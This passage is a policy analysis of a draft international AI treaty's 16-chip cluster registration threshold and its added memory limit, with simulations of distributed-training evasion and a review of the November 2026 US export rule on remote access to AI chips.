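The paperwork is the lightest requirement. A government has to submit a register of its covered clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. For the Ohio centre, that means listing 128 chips, and its staff probably keep such a list already.

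Moving chips is harder, because the government must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and the technical body must approve it first. Scher and colleagues include a presumption of approval for transfers between or within treaty members, so most requests would go through, but only after the wait. The rule covers any transfer of AI chips, with no exemption for a single replacement part. If Marlowe's hardware fails as often as Meta's did, something will break every eight or nine days. Not every fault needs a new chip, but each one that does could mean a 14-day wait.

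A broken chip also stays on the register as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. A university that normally returns faulty chips to the manufacturer under warranty would need an arrangement to do so.

The chips have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach. For example, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get there within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which would be easy for most campuses. Governments should also try to keep AI chips apart from other kinds of computer. In Ohio, the 32 machines with H100s belong to a system of 378, so the centre would have to split it up. Scher and colleagues concede that this rule may cause more trouble than it saves.

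Inside the facility, owners would have to accept continuous checks on how they use the chips. Possible methods in the draft include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the jobs that owners declare. If the technical body decides that its methods can't rule out banned training at a site, the owner must switch the chips off.

Many small owners would also have to move their chips. An appendix to the draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of monitored facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 could stay where they are if inspectors can secure them. All three university machines fall below the 1,000 limit, although the government might make one of their current buildings a monitored site and bring other owners' chips there.

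The draft's deadlines conflict. Its text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to continue until the second year. An owner of three servers would be breaking the rules for most of that time unless the authorities made allowances.

### A hospital and a rendering company

The businesses that a 16-chip line reaches don't usually publish their hardware, so the two here are imaginary.

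A hospital group that buys one B200 server to run software that reads X-rays would have to register it, because the server has 18.2 H100-equivalents and 1,440 GB of memory. The server would need about 21 months of continuous training to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the group has no reason to try. The draft allows running existing models, and the technical body can exempt medical technology from the training limits. Neither provision exempts the server from registration, inspection or relocation.

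Suppose a rendering company has 25 artists, each with two RTX 5090s in their workstation. The 50 cards add up to about 21 H100-equivalents. Rahman counts rendering farms as safe because gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory than AI chips do, and the paper's limit applies only to the more expensive kind. The draft treaty refers to "accelerator memory" without specifying a kind, and in any case the company is over the limit on speed.

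The company might also show up in sales records, because Scher and colleagues want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An order for three RTX 5090s is above that threshold, though a single card is well below it.

### Keeping the chips and using them remotely

Scher and colleagues answer the complaint about relocation by pointing out that owners would keep their chips. They don't consider it "overly onerous" for a lab to log in from its own offices to servers that have been moved to a monitored data centre, as cloud customers already do with rented servers.

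The reply is convincing for Marlowe, which is housed at SLAC, a national physics laboratory that Stanford runs. Its users already apply for time and connect over the network, according to Stanford Research Computing. A biologist who logs in from a campus office wouldn't notice if the racks were in another county. According to Nvidia's *Stanford's DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery*, the university's leaders wanted the machine partly to attract and keep good faculty and students. It could still serve that purpose if Stanford kept deciding who gets time on it.

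Most teaching could continue too. Students can submit jobs to Marlowe through a web page, and could do the same with a machine elsewhere. Courses in which students build and rewire servers would be harder to run, because each change to the hardware could involve the inspectors. A graphics lab would be hard to move, since its cards drive the screens in front of the students. The rendering company has the same problem. It could move a separate room of overnight rendering machines, if it had one, but its artists need the cards in their workstations.

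The comparison with cloud computing is weaker for confidential data. A hospital that rents cloud servers chooses the provider and signs a contract that binds the provider. Under the treaty, the hospital's own server would go to a site the hospital hadn't chosen, where international inspectors could ask to rerun its jobs. If a job reads patients' scans, a full rerun would need those scans too.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see only what verification requires, and they would have the technical body adopt less intrusive checks for sensitive sites. But their draft defines sensitivity in terms of national security, and their examples are military and intelligence data centres. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body's staff would get supervised access to all the training data, with logs and protections against copying. The hospital's server would reach that limit after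 about six and a half days of continuous training, so the hospital could adjust a model over a weekend without showing anyone its patients' records.

The cost to universities and businesses depends on who pays for the new premises. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. They note that the US government would have to pay compensation if it seized chips under its power to take private property for public use. A B200 server running all year at 14.3 kilowatts, the maximum that Nvidia lists, uses about 125,000 kilowatt-hours, so free electricity would be a useful inducement.

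Moving data would take time. Marlowe's main storage holds 2.5 petabytes. Copying all of it to another site would take a little over two days on the cluster's 100-gigabit campus link and about 230 days on a one-gigabit business line. Owners with large datasets would therefore have to move their storage along with the chips or pay for a much faster connection.

The biggest loss for a university might be slower training after its chips are moved. The technical body could cap the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs far faster connections than running a finished model does. A hospital that only runs finished models might not notice the cap, but university researchers train models all the time. Most of their models are tiny by the treaty's standards, yet a cap strict enough to prevent banned training could slow their work as well. Unlike cloud customers, who can change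 providers if a service is too slow, owners under the treaty could only ask the technical body to relax the cap.

### How many owners each threshold would catch

The number of owners in this position is much less certain than the duties they would face. Scher and colleagues give no count for any threshold. For their timetable, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. They fit the distribution to data on AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025.

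On such a curve:

Clusters above size s = clusters above 1,000 × (1,000 ÷ s)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly clusters become rarer as their size increases. If it is 1, a threshold of 100 covers ten times as many clusters as a threshold of 1,000, and each tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of chips. If it is below 1, most chips are in the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues report that the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities, which suggests an exponent of about 1 or less. The table shows what two possible values would mean for every 100 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

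| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Clusters caught if a = 0.5 | Clusters caught if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 791 | 6,250 |

The 16-chip line would catch between eight and 63 times as many clusters as a 1,000-chip line. Even this wide range probably understates the uncertainty, because the lower half of the table is entirely extrapolated, and a curve fitted to supercomputers is a poor guide to a cupboard with three servers in it. The figures are also for clusters, and one university might own several.

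Sales records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have resold it or divided an order among five offices. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 or more chips on its own territory, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or 16. They rate satellite pictures as only somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no value below that. For the smallest clusters, they have more confidence in compulsory reporting, payments to owners who come forward, and sting operations against illegal dealers.

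Some chips never appeared in legitimate sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If only a tenth of the lower figure were in three-server clusters, more than 400 covered clusters would be missing from those records.

The evidence is better for universities than for businesses. Stanford, Texas A&M and the Ohio centre all publish exact chip counts, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to get records of academic purchases easily. A low threshold would therefore probably put most university clusters on the register quickly, while the authorities were still looking for privately owned clusters of the same size.

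Even the lower estimate would require a lot of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities, by Scher and colleagues' count. If there were 100 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the 16-chip line would bring the total number of clusters to at least as many as the agency monitors, and perhaps to several thousand. The strongest practical reason for relocating small clusters is that inspectors can't be in thousands of server rooms at once.

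### Lighter duties for small owners

Drafters could instead keep the low threshold and ask less of the owners just above it. A small owner would register its chips, leave them where they are and accept visits, with no permanent monitoring. The draft already allows the technical body to use different checks for different clusters.

The 90-day interval between register updates gives a natural upper limit on cluster size for this lighter group. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, so a cluster needs roughly 130 H100-equivalents to finish a banned run within 90 days. If inspectors visited smaller clusters at each register update, at least one visit would fall during any banned run. The Ohio centre, with 128, would just qualify for this group, but Marlowe, with 248, would not.

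Quarterly visits would do much less to enforce the draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach that limit in 73 days, so even the smallest registered cluster could complete a forbidden run between two visits. Inspectors would have to turn up unannounced or check the owner's records of past jobs, which the owner could falsify.

Some small owners could accept a technical restriction in place of frequent visits. A hospital with several servers that only run finished models could agree to connect them with slow cables, which would make it impractical to train a model on all of them together. This wouldn't work for the hospital with a single B200 server, because its eight chips exchange data inside the server.

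Software that reports a chip's location is another option. Scher and colleagues consider it somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips but do not count on it for larger ones, since a government could defeat it. Owners could also refuse to install it, which a treaty could solve by letting small owners choose between the software and moving their chips. Remotely checking what a chip is doing as well as where it is would be better still, but secure versions of that technology may be two to five years away.

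Repairs need the simplest change. The technical body could give owners standing permission to replace a failed chip with an identical one and report it in the next quarterly update. The site's total computing power would stay the same, and the failed chip would remain on the register until it was destroyed.

These concessions work better with private owners than with governments that want to cheat. A state that controls its universities could register 80 clusters of 125 H100-equivalents, 10,000 in total, with each cluster small enough to qualify for lighter duties. Inspectors would know where every chip was, which is better than having hidden sites. But the state could train one model across all 80 clusters and finish long before the next round of visits, even if the slow links between them made training much less efficient.

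The technical body could respond by limiting how many lightly monitored clusters each country may have, or by allowing none in countries whose governments it distrusts. Scher and colleagues worry that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if members consider the rules unfair. A limit per country would invite that complaint, especially from the United States if it has more small university clusters than China does.

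## Why a memory limit was added to the 16-chip line

MIRI's original draft of November 2025 measured a cluster only by its speed. According to Rahman, so did every other cluster threshold that anyone had proposed or enacted. In April 2026 MIRI added the limit of 1,280 GB of fast memory, which can cover a cluster even if its chips are slow.

The memory limit was meant to hinder distributed training. The draft already banned such training on undeclared chips, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). An inspector who finds 16 chips in a room can't easily show that they are part of a larger cluster. The drafters had counted on slow internet connections to make distributed training impractical, but research has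 since weakened that assumption.

### Training in many places at once

In a data centre, the chips that train a model exchange results constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining results with the others. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that these methods often cut the communication between copies by up to 500 times, which may make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

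They use "distributed training" only for runs in which one organisation controls all the sites. In what they call "decentralised training", volunteers contribute their own machines and nobody is in charge. A registration threshold suits distributed training better. The draft's definition would also treat the volunteers' machines as a single cluster, but no volunteer would be in a position to declare it.

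Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to stay under a regulator's threshold, much as someone might split a large bank deposit to avoid a report. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it, but they think the new methods make it much more feasible. They also point out that training a given model on scattered chips takes at least as much computation as training it at one site. A treaty therefore still has good reason to count chips, but counting them site by site gives less protection than it used to.

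### How memory limits the size of a model

Clusters of the same speed can have very different amounts of memory. Rahman compares several just under 16 H100-equivalents. Seventeen of Google's TPU v6e chips have 544 GB of fast memory, 26 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips have 3,328 GB, and 50 A100s have 4,000 GB. An owner of A100s can therefore have about three times as much memory as an owner of H100s before reaching the speed limit.

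A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and during training the chips store several working values for each one. Rahman estimates that a site with 1,280 GB can train a model of about 91 billion parameters and a site with 4,000 GB can train one of about 240 billion, or roughly 14 to 17 bytes per parameter. If every site trains its own copy, adding more sites doesn't make room for a larger model.

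A small model can absorb only so much training. Rahman uses a 2022 result known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives the best model size for each amount of compute. A developer who spends far more than that on a small model gets a worse result than the same compute would have bought with a larger one. The figures in Rahman's paper imply this relation:

Compute that suits a model ≈ 150 × (number of parameters)²

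With 14 bytes per parameter, the relation gives the memory needed to train the model that best suits each limit.

| Training compute | Best model size | Memory needed to train it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 82 billion parameters | about 1,100 GB |
| 10^25 FLOP | 258 billion | about 3,600 GB |
| 10^26 FLOP | 816 billion | about 11,400 GB |

Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a model sized for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a third of the memory needed at 10^25 and a ninth of that needed at 10^26. If a treaty limited only speed, a site could stay under the limit with enough A100s to hold a model sized for almost 10^25 FLOP.

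### The simulation

In a paper MIRI published in May 2026, Rahman examines whether a well-funded developer could train a model of the size that current laws regulate without registering. In the scenario, no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the authorities are looking for them. Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much computation such a network would waste, and used it to find the cheapest hardware that reaches each target.

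The simulated developer has 740 days. Rahman takes that figure from a formula by researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI:

Longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

The idea is that a developer who trains for too long will be overtaken by one who starts later with better chips, better methods or more money. At today's growth rates, the formula gives about four and a half months. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, Rahman assumed much slower growth under it: 6% a year for chips, 50% for software and 3% for spending. That gives about two years, which happens to match the wait that Scher and colleagues chose by judgement for a single cluster of 16 chips.

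Under this formula, the longest sensible run would be more than 11 years if the research ban worked perfectly and software stopped improving. A patient violator could then get by with far fewer sites, because no better method would make the run obsolete.

The simulator starts with the operations that the chips perform and subtracts the losses from training separate copies and combining them over slow connections. This gives the compute that a single data centre would have needed. If the model is too small for its training budget, the simulator subtracts more. The result is quality-adjusted compute, the amount that a well-planned run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

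The table shows Rahman's results under the original, speed-only definition. The targets are for compute after the first deduction. The column of sites without losses uses the draft's arithmetic, in which 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Target | Sites without losses | Sites in the simulation | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 1 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
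| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 10 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 21 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 38 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 100 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs include chips, servers and networking equipment, but not buildings, electricity or staff. Neither the EU nor California requires anyone to register a cluster, so those rows show what would happen if a treaty combined their training thresholds with MIRI's 16-chip line.

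This also assumes that the developer is willing to wait two years. To finish in six months, the networks would need at least four times as many sites, so at least eight for 10^24 FLOP. Rahman says that developers could still exceed the limits in six months.

### Which limits the 16-chip line protects

At 10^24 FLOP, the 16-chip line does little more than force a violator to split its chips between two sites. Two sites are easy to staff, and a medium-sized company could afford the $1.6 million cost. Forcing the same 32 H100s into ten sites would require a threshold of about three, and eight high-end gaming cards in one room would exceed it.

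The line is a much heavier burden at 10^26 FLOP, where the violator needs about 75,000 chips across 4,706 sites. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, two sites could do the same work in two years, before losses. Rahman doesn't list site counts for higher thresholds but finds that costs rise much more slowly when sites can be larger.

The draft therefore pairs the 16-chip line with the training limit it protects least. This may not be a mistake, because the drafters care less about whether a secret run reaches 10^24 FLOP than about how far past it the run could go. A run that barely exceeds that limit would probably produce a model no better than those already available to download.

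The 16-chip line does better by that measure. The 34-site network costs $31 million and produces a model about as good as one trained with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre, roughly one and a half times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. Spending $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much, raises the quality-adjusted figure only a little over threefold, to about the compute used for GPT-4.

A violator could gain as much by waiting for software to improve, which it would do about 3.4 times over in three years at the 50% a year that Rahman assumes. Once a developer has a few dozen sites, it gains more from a leaky research ban than from several thousand more sites.

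The two ways of counting also differ on when a violator breaks the rules. The draft counts all operations performed, including wasted ones. In the 34-site case, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so the run would pass a limit of 10^25 well before it was as useful as an ordinary run of 10^25 operations. The violation would therefore occur early, but someone would still have to detect it.

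Rahman warns that quality-adjusted compute is too pessimistic when a model is only moderately overtrained. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The discount is more believable at 10^26 FLOP, where the model gets about 51 times the training that suits its size, than at 10^25 FLOP, where it gets seven times that amount.

The simulation covers only pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication. Rahman and Kryś et al. both observe that post-training is easier to spread across sites. The draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP was already the easiest limit for a single 16-chip site to break. Doing so would take one site 73 days, and more sites would shorten that.

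### What the amendment adds

Under the 1,280 GB limit, a violator who wants a model too large for one site must either train a smaller one that fits, which wastes much of the compute, or split each copy of the model between sites, which slows the work and requires more sites. Rahman estimates that a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

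For the 34-site case, that means roughly 170 sites and a total cost of about $46 million. Both estimates can hold only if each site costs about 30% of what it did before, which is plausible because the memory limit allows fewer chips at each site.

An extra $15 million would not stop somebody who was ready to spend $31 million. The additional sites are a bigger obstacle, because each one adds to the risk of exposure. A simple formula shows how quickly that risk grows:

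Chance that at least one site is exposed = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per site)^(sites × years)

Over two years, the results are:

| Sites | If each site has a 0.1% chance per year | If each site has a 1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 34 | 7% | 50% |
| 170 | 29% | 97% |

The percentages per site are invented, and the formula assumes that each site's risk is independent. If intelligence services found one site in a hundred each year, the memory limit would raise the chance of exposure from about 50% to near certainty. If they found one in a thousand, most networks of 170 sites would still go unnoticed for two years. Exposing one site might not reveal the others, but it would give investigators somewhere to start.

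The amendment doesn't change the two-site result. Each of those sites has 16 H100s and exactly 1,280 GB of memory, and the definition covers only clusters with more than that. The 4,706 sites in the 10^26 case also have 1,280 GB each. The memory limit matters between these extremes, where the cheapest networks under the old definition relied on sites with more memory. To hinder a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit would have to be below the roughly 1,100 GB that the best model for such a run needs.

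The exact memory limit also matters for mid-sized sites. In the 34-site case, each site has about 2,300 GB. The inconsistent limit of 4,000 GB in Rahman's paper would leave all 34 unregistered and eliminate the estimated increase in sites and cost.

The memory limit may help more with the post-training ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest downloadable models at around 1 TB. A site with 1,280 GB can run such a model, but retraining all of it would take several times as much memory. Methods that change only a small part of a model need less, so the limit would hinder thorough retraining more than light retraining. It would do almost nothing to stop people from running a dangerous model that is already trained.

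The new limit burdens the treaty's two main members unequally. An owner of H100s has to register at the 17th chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so its owner has to register at the 11th chip, when the cluster is only about as fast as 6.7 H100s. Chinese negotiators might reasonably object, since owners of Chinese chips would have to register clusters less than half as fast as the largest undeclared H100 cluster. The limit would be even stricter for owners of A100s, who would have to register at about 5.4 H100-equivalents.

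### Does it close the loophole?

In its April announcement, MIRI wrote that the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole" and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model. In a paper seven weeks later, Rahman put the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP and wrote that the memory limit "does not make evasion impossible". Rahman rated the limit moderately effective against both governments and private groups, and recommended combining it with whistleblower rewards, inspections and chip tracking.

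The paper's more modest claim fits the numbers better than MIRI's announcement, which describes a network of tens of thousands of sites, too many to keep secret. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and in the simulation a run of that size needs two sites. The announcement might be right for a model at the 2026 frontier.

Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, is also more cautious than the announcement. If distributed training improves enough to threaten the treaty, Barnett thinks a memory limit might be sufficient. If it isn't, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

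### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The simulation extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies, so its results are much more reliable at the bottom of the table than at the top.

The two-site case uses two copies, a number well within the range of the experiments, and a model of 91 billion parameters. The largest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, came close to that scale. It trained a model of 72.7 billion parameters with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of MIRI's limit. Rahman checked the simulator against this run and found that the run did better than several of the simulator's cautious assumptions.

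Nobody has tried anything like the 4,706-site case. It relies on splitting each copy of the model between sites, a method that is especially sensitive to Rahman's assumptions. Under less favourable assumptions, splitting each copy into eight parts would reduce the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network by 49%. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass the existing thresholds but is substantially uncertain about exact figures beyond 10^26 FLOP.

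Some of the simulator's other assumptions favour the violator. One is that the developer has enough good text for the largest runs without repeating any, which would be more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web. Another is that no sites fail or report late. However, distributed training is an active field, and better methods would reduce the number of sites needed.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) offers a partial check from outside MIRI. It estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute, and it extends the same rule to much larger networks. By that rule, 34 sites would need about twice the compute of a single data centre, and 101 sites about two and a half times. Rahman's figures are 2.7 and 3.9, which include some losses that Epoch's rule leaves out, so the simulator makes violation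 look harder than Epoch's rule does. The check is not fully independent, because both rely on the same published experiments.

Epoch AI agrees that training frontier models over the internet is technically feasible. It doubts that the companies and volunteers now trying it will gather enough chips this decade, since their largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models. That doubt applies much less to a government. The 75,000 chips in Rahman's largest case are about half a percent of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates the world had at the end of 2025.

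Rahman works at the institute that proposed the 16-chip line, and one of the draft's authors gave extensive feedback on the paper. These ties don't seem to have softened the main finding that violators could get around the institute's own proposal for under $2 million. The claim that the amendment would impose little burden on ordinary owners deserves more suspicion, since newer servers exceed 1,280 GB on their own. MIRI has published the simulator and its code, so other researchers can test the results with their own assumptions.

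### Lower limits and other measures

To make the memory limit protect MIRI's ban, a drafter could halve it to 640 GB. A site could then train a model of at most about 46 billion parameters, the right size for a run of only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A violator aiming for 10^24 would have to waste compute on a small model or split the training between sites. An owner of one eight-chip H100 server, which has exactly 640 GB, would still be exempt, but an owner of two would have to register. The number of small owners on the register would grow again, and inspectors already struggle to find clusters of that size.

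Governments could also count operations on the chips themselves, which would make the number of sites matter less. H100s already have counters that track operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but enforcing a limit would require additional circuitry. Chips already sold would not have it, including the old A100s that led MIRI to amend its definition.

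## The 12-million-TPP line in the November 2026 US export rule

The United States already applies a threshold to AI computing power outside its borders. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre has needed a government licence if they know the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the speed of about 758 H100s. The threshold counts computing power that customers rent, whoever owns the chips.

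The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule as "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Before the rule, Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China.

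Accounts of the rule date it to 15, 16 or 19 November because BIS announced it on the 15th and published it later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the text went on public display on the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must already comply because it is an interim final rule. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

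### What counts towards the 12 million

The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the 759th H100 crosses the 12-million line. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the 334th chip crosses it. A customer could rent four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks without bringing the data centre over the line, but not five.

The threshold applies to computing power rented to customers from listed countries, whatever the size of the data centre. A site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence, while a site with 100,000 H100s and no customers from those countries doesn't need one under this threshold. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary counts too.

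Law firms describe the count slightly differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to computing provided to "companies" from the listed countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" company. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers is over the line on the first description and well under it on the second. A treaty that counted rented chips would have to state whether the count is per customer or across all customers.

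The threshold also depends on computing speed, regardless of how long the rental lasts. Read literally, the rule requires a licence when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend, but not when it rents 700 for two years. The second customer could do more than 250 times as much computation as the first.

The rule counts linked sites as one. Holland & Knight describes linked sites as separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as a single pool, and Morrison Foerster adds that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. MIRI's draft can treat sites as one based on connection speed alone, whereas the US test depends on how the sites operate. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one service among several buildings. The test is less effective when a customer rents from unrelated operators. Fourteen rentals of just under 758 H100s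 would supply 10,000, and each operator would see a customer below the threshold. If the customer trained one model across all of them, the sites might become linked, but the operators might not know it.

### A second test, based on the customer's share

Staying under 12 million TPP does not clear exports for every Chinese customer. An older US control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this phrase has always covered a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user is such an entity, with "primary" meaning more than half of the total computing.

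The two tests together give a threshold that depends on the size of the site:

| Size of the data centre (H100s) | Rental to one Chinese company that triggers a licence | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | more than 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | more than 758 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | more than 758 | 0.8% |

The half-share test is stricter than the 12-million-TPP line for any site with fewer than about 1,517 H100s. Above that size the 12-million-TPP line is stricter, and the operator of a very large data centre has to track a customer who uses less than a hundredth of its chips.

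BIS's claim that the half-share test isn't new has annoyed lawyers, because it implies that data centres have been breaking the law since 2023. BIS invites companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, and BIS's earlier positions support that view. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had lobbied for a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

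A treaty would face the same dispute if it limited the chips a country may "have" without mentioning rented ones. A country could stay within the limits at home while its companies trained models on chips in a country that had not joined.

### Who has to find out about the customers

A company that sells or ships chips needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre over the threshold, and knowledge includes having reason to know. Suppliers might try to avoid knowing by not asking, so the rule requires them to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers, according to Holland & Knight. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

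The duty then passes to whoever holds the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), installed chips can come under the rule when their use changes. If a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for Thai customers and later offers 900 of them to a Chinese company, it needs BIS's permission even though no chip has moved. The supplier must warn the buyer of this when it sells the chips.

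The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as including customers from unlisted countries that train models for a company from a listed country, help to train them, or provide models to such a company. A data centre might therefore have to ask a customer in Tokyo who will use its finished model.

Industry lawyers expect this part to be the hardest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts may not entitle them to. Holland & Knight calls the rule a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, manufacturers, exporters and cloud providers. Katten is a little less concerned about data centres in allied countries, since they can keep buying US chips, but it still tells them to review their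 customers' ownership. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to address the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments, and says the government still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. Unusually, the agency also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

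### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can rent more than 12 million TPP without a licence if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. Using this exemption requires an online report.

The definition refers to "SI tools", which means AI tools, so the exemption has nothing to do with superhuman systems. An executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explains.

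The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on how the chips are used, which a chip count can't show. A retailer's rented chips could recommend products during the day and train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" rules this out, but a report filed by an interested party is weak evidence that it isn't happening. A treaty that exempted clusters because of their purpose would need regular checks on that purpose, and these would require roughly the same monitoring that the exemption was supposed to avoid.

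The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipments appear in monthly reports. The requirement depends on the destination, so a Malaysian hospital that orders one eight-chip server may need a licence even though the server is far below 12 million TPP.

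### Two other American lines

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for allies and caps for many other countries. The rule exempted small orders as posing no significant security risk. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year.

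That comes to almost exactly 1,700 H100s, presumably the number the drafters started from. But 1,700 H100s have a TPP of 26,900,800, slightly over the rounded limit, so a recipient could have taken only 1,699.

The exemption limited yearly deliveries but not the total a buyer could accumulate. A buyer who ordered 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January could have had 3,398 within a few weeks. Five years of full orders would have brought the total to about 8,500, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. A yearly limit is simple for exporters to apply because they know what they have shipped that year, but a treaty threshold needs to be based on how many chips a site holds.

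No exporter ever had to work with the limit, because BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the low-volume exemption.

In March 2026, between the two rules, the press reported on a draft with steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. It would have required small buyers to agree not to link their chips together. Holland & Knight's list of changes in the November rule doesn't include the draft's steps. The November rule replaced worldwide licensing with narrower controls on particular destinations and customers.

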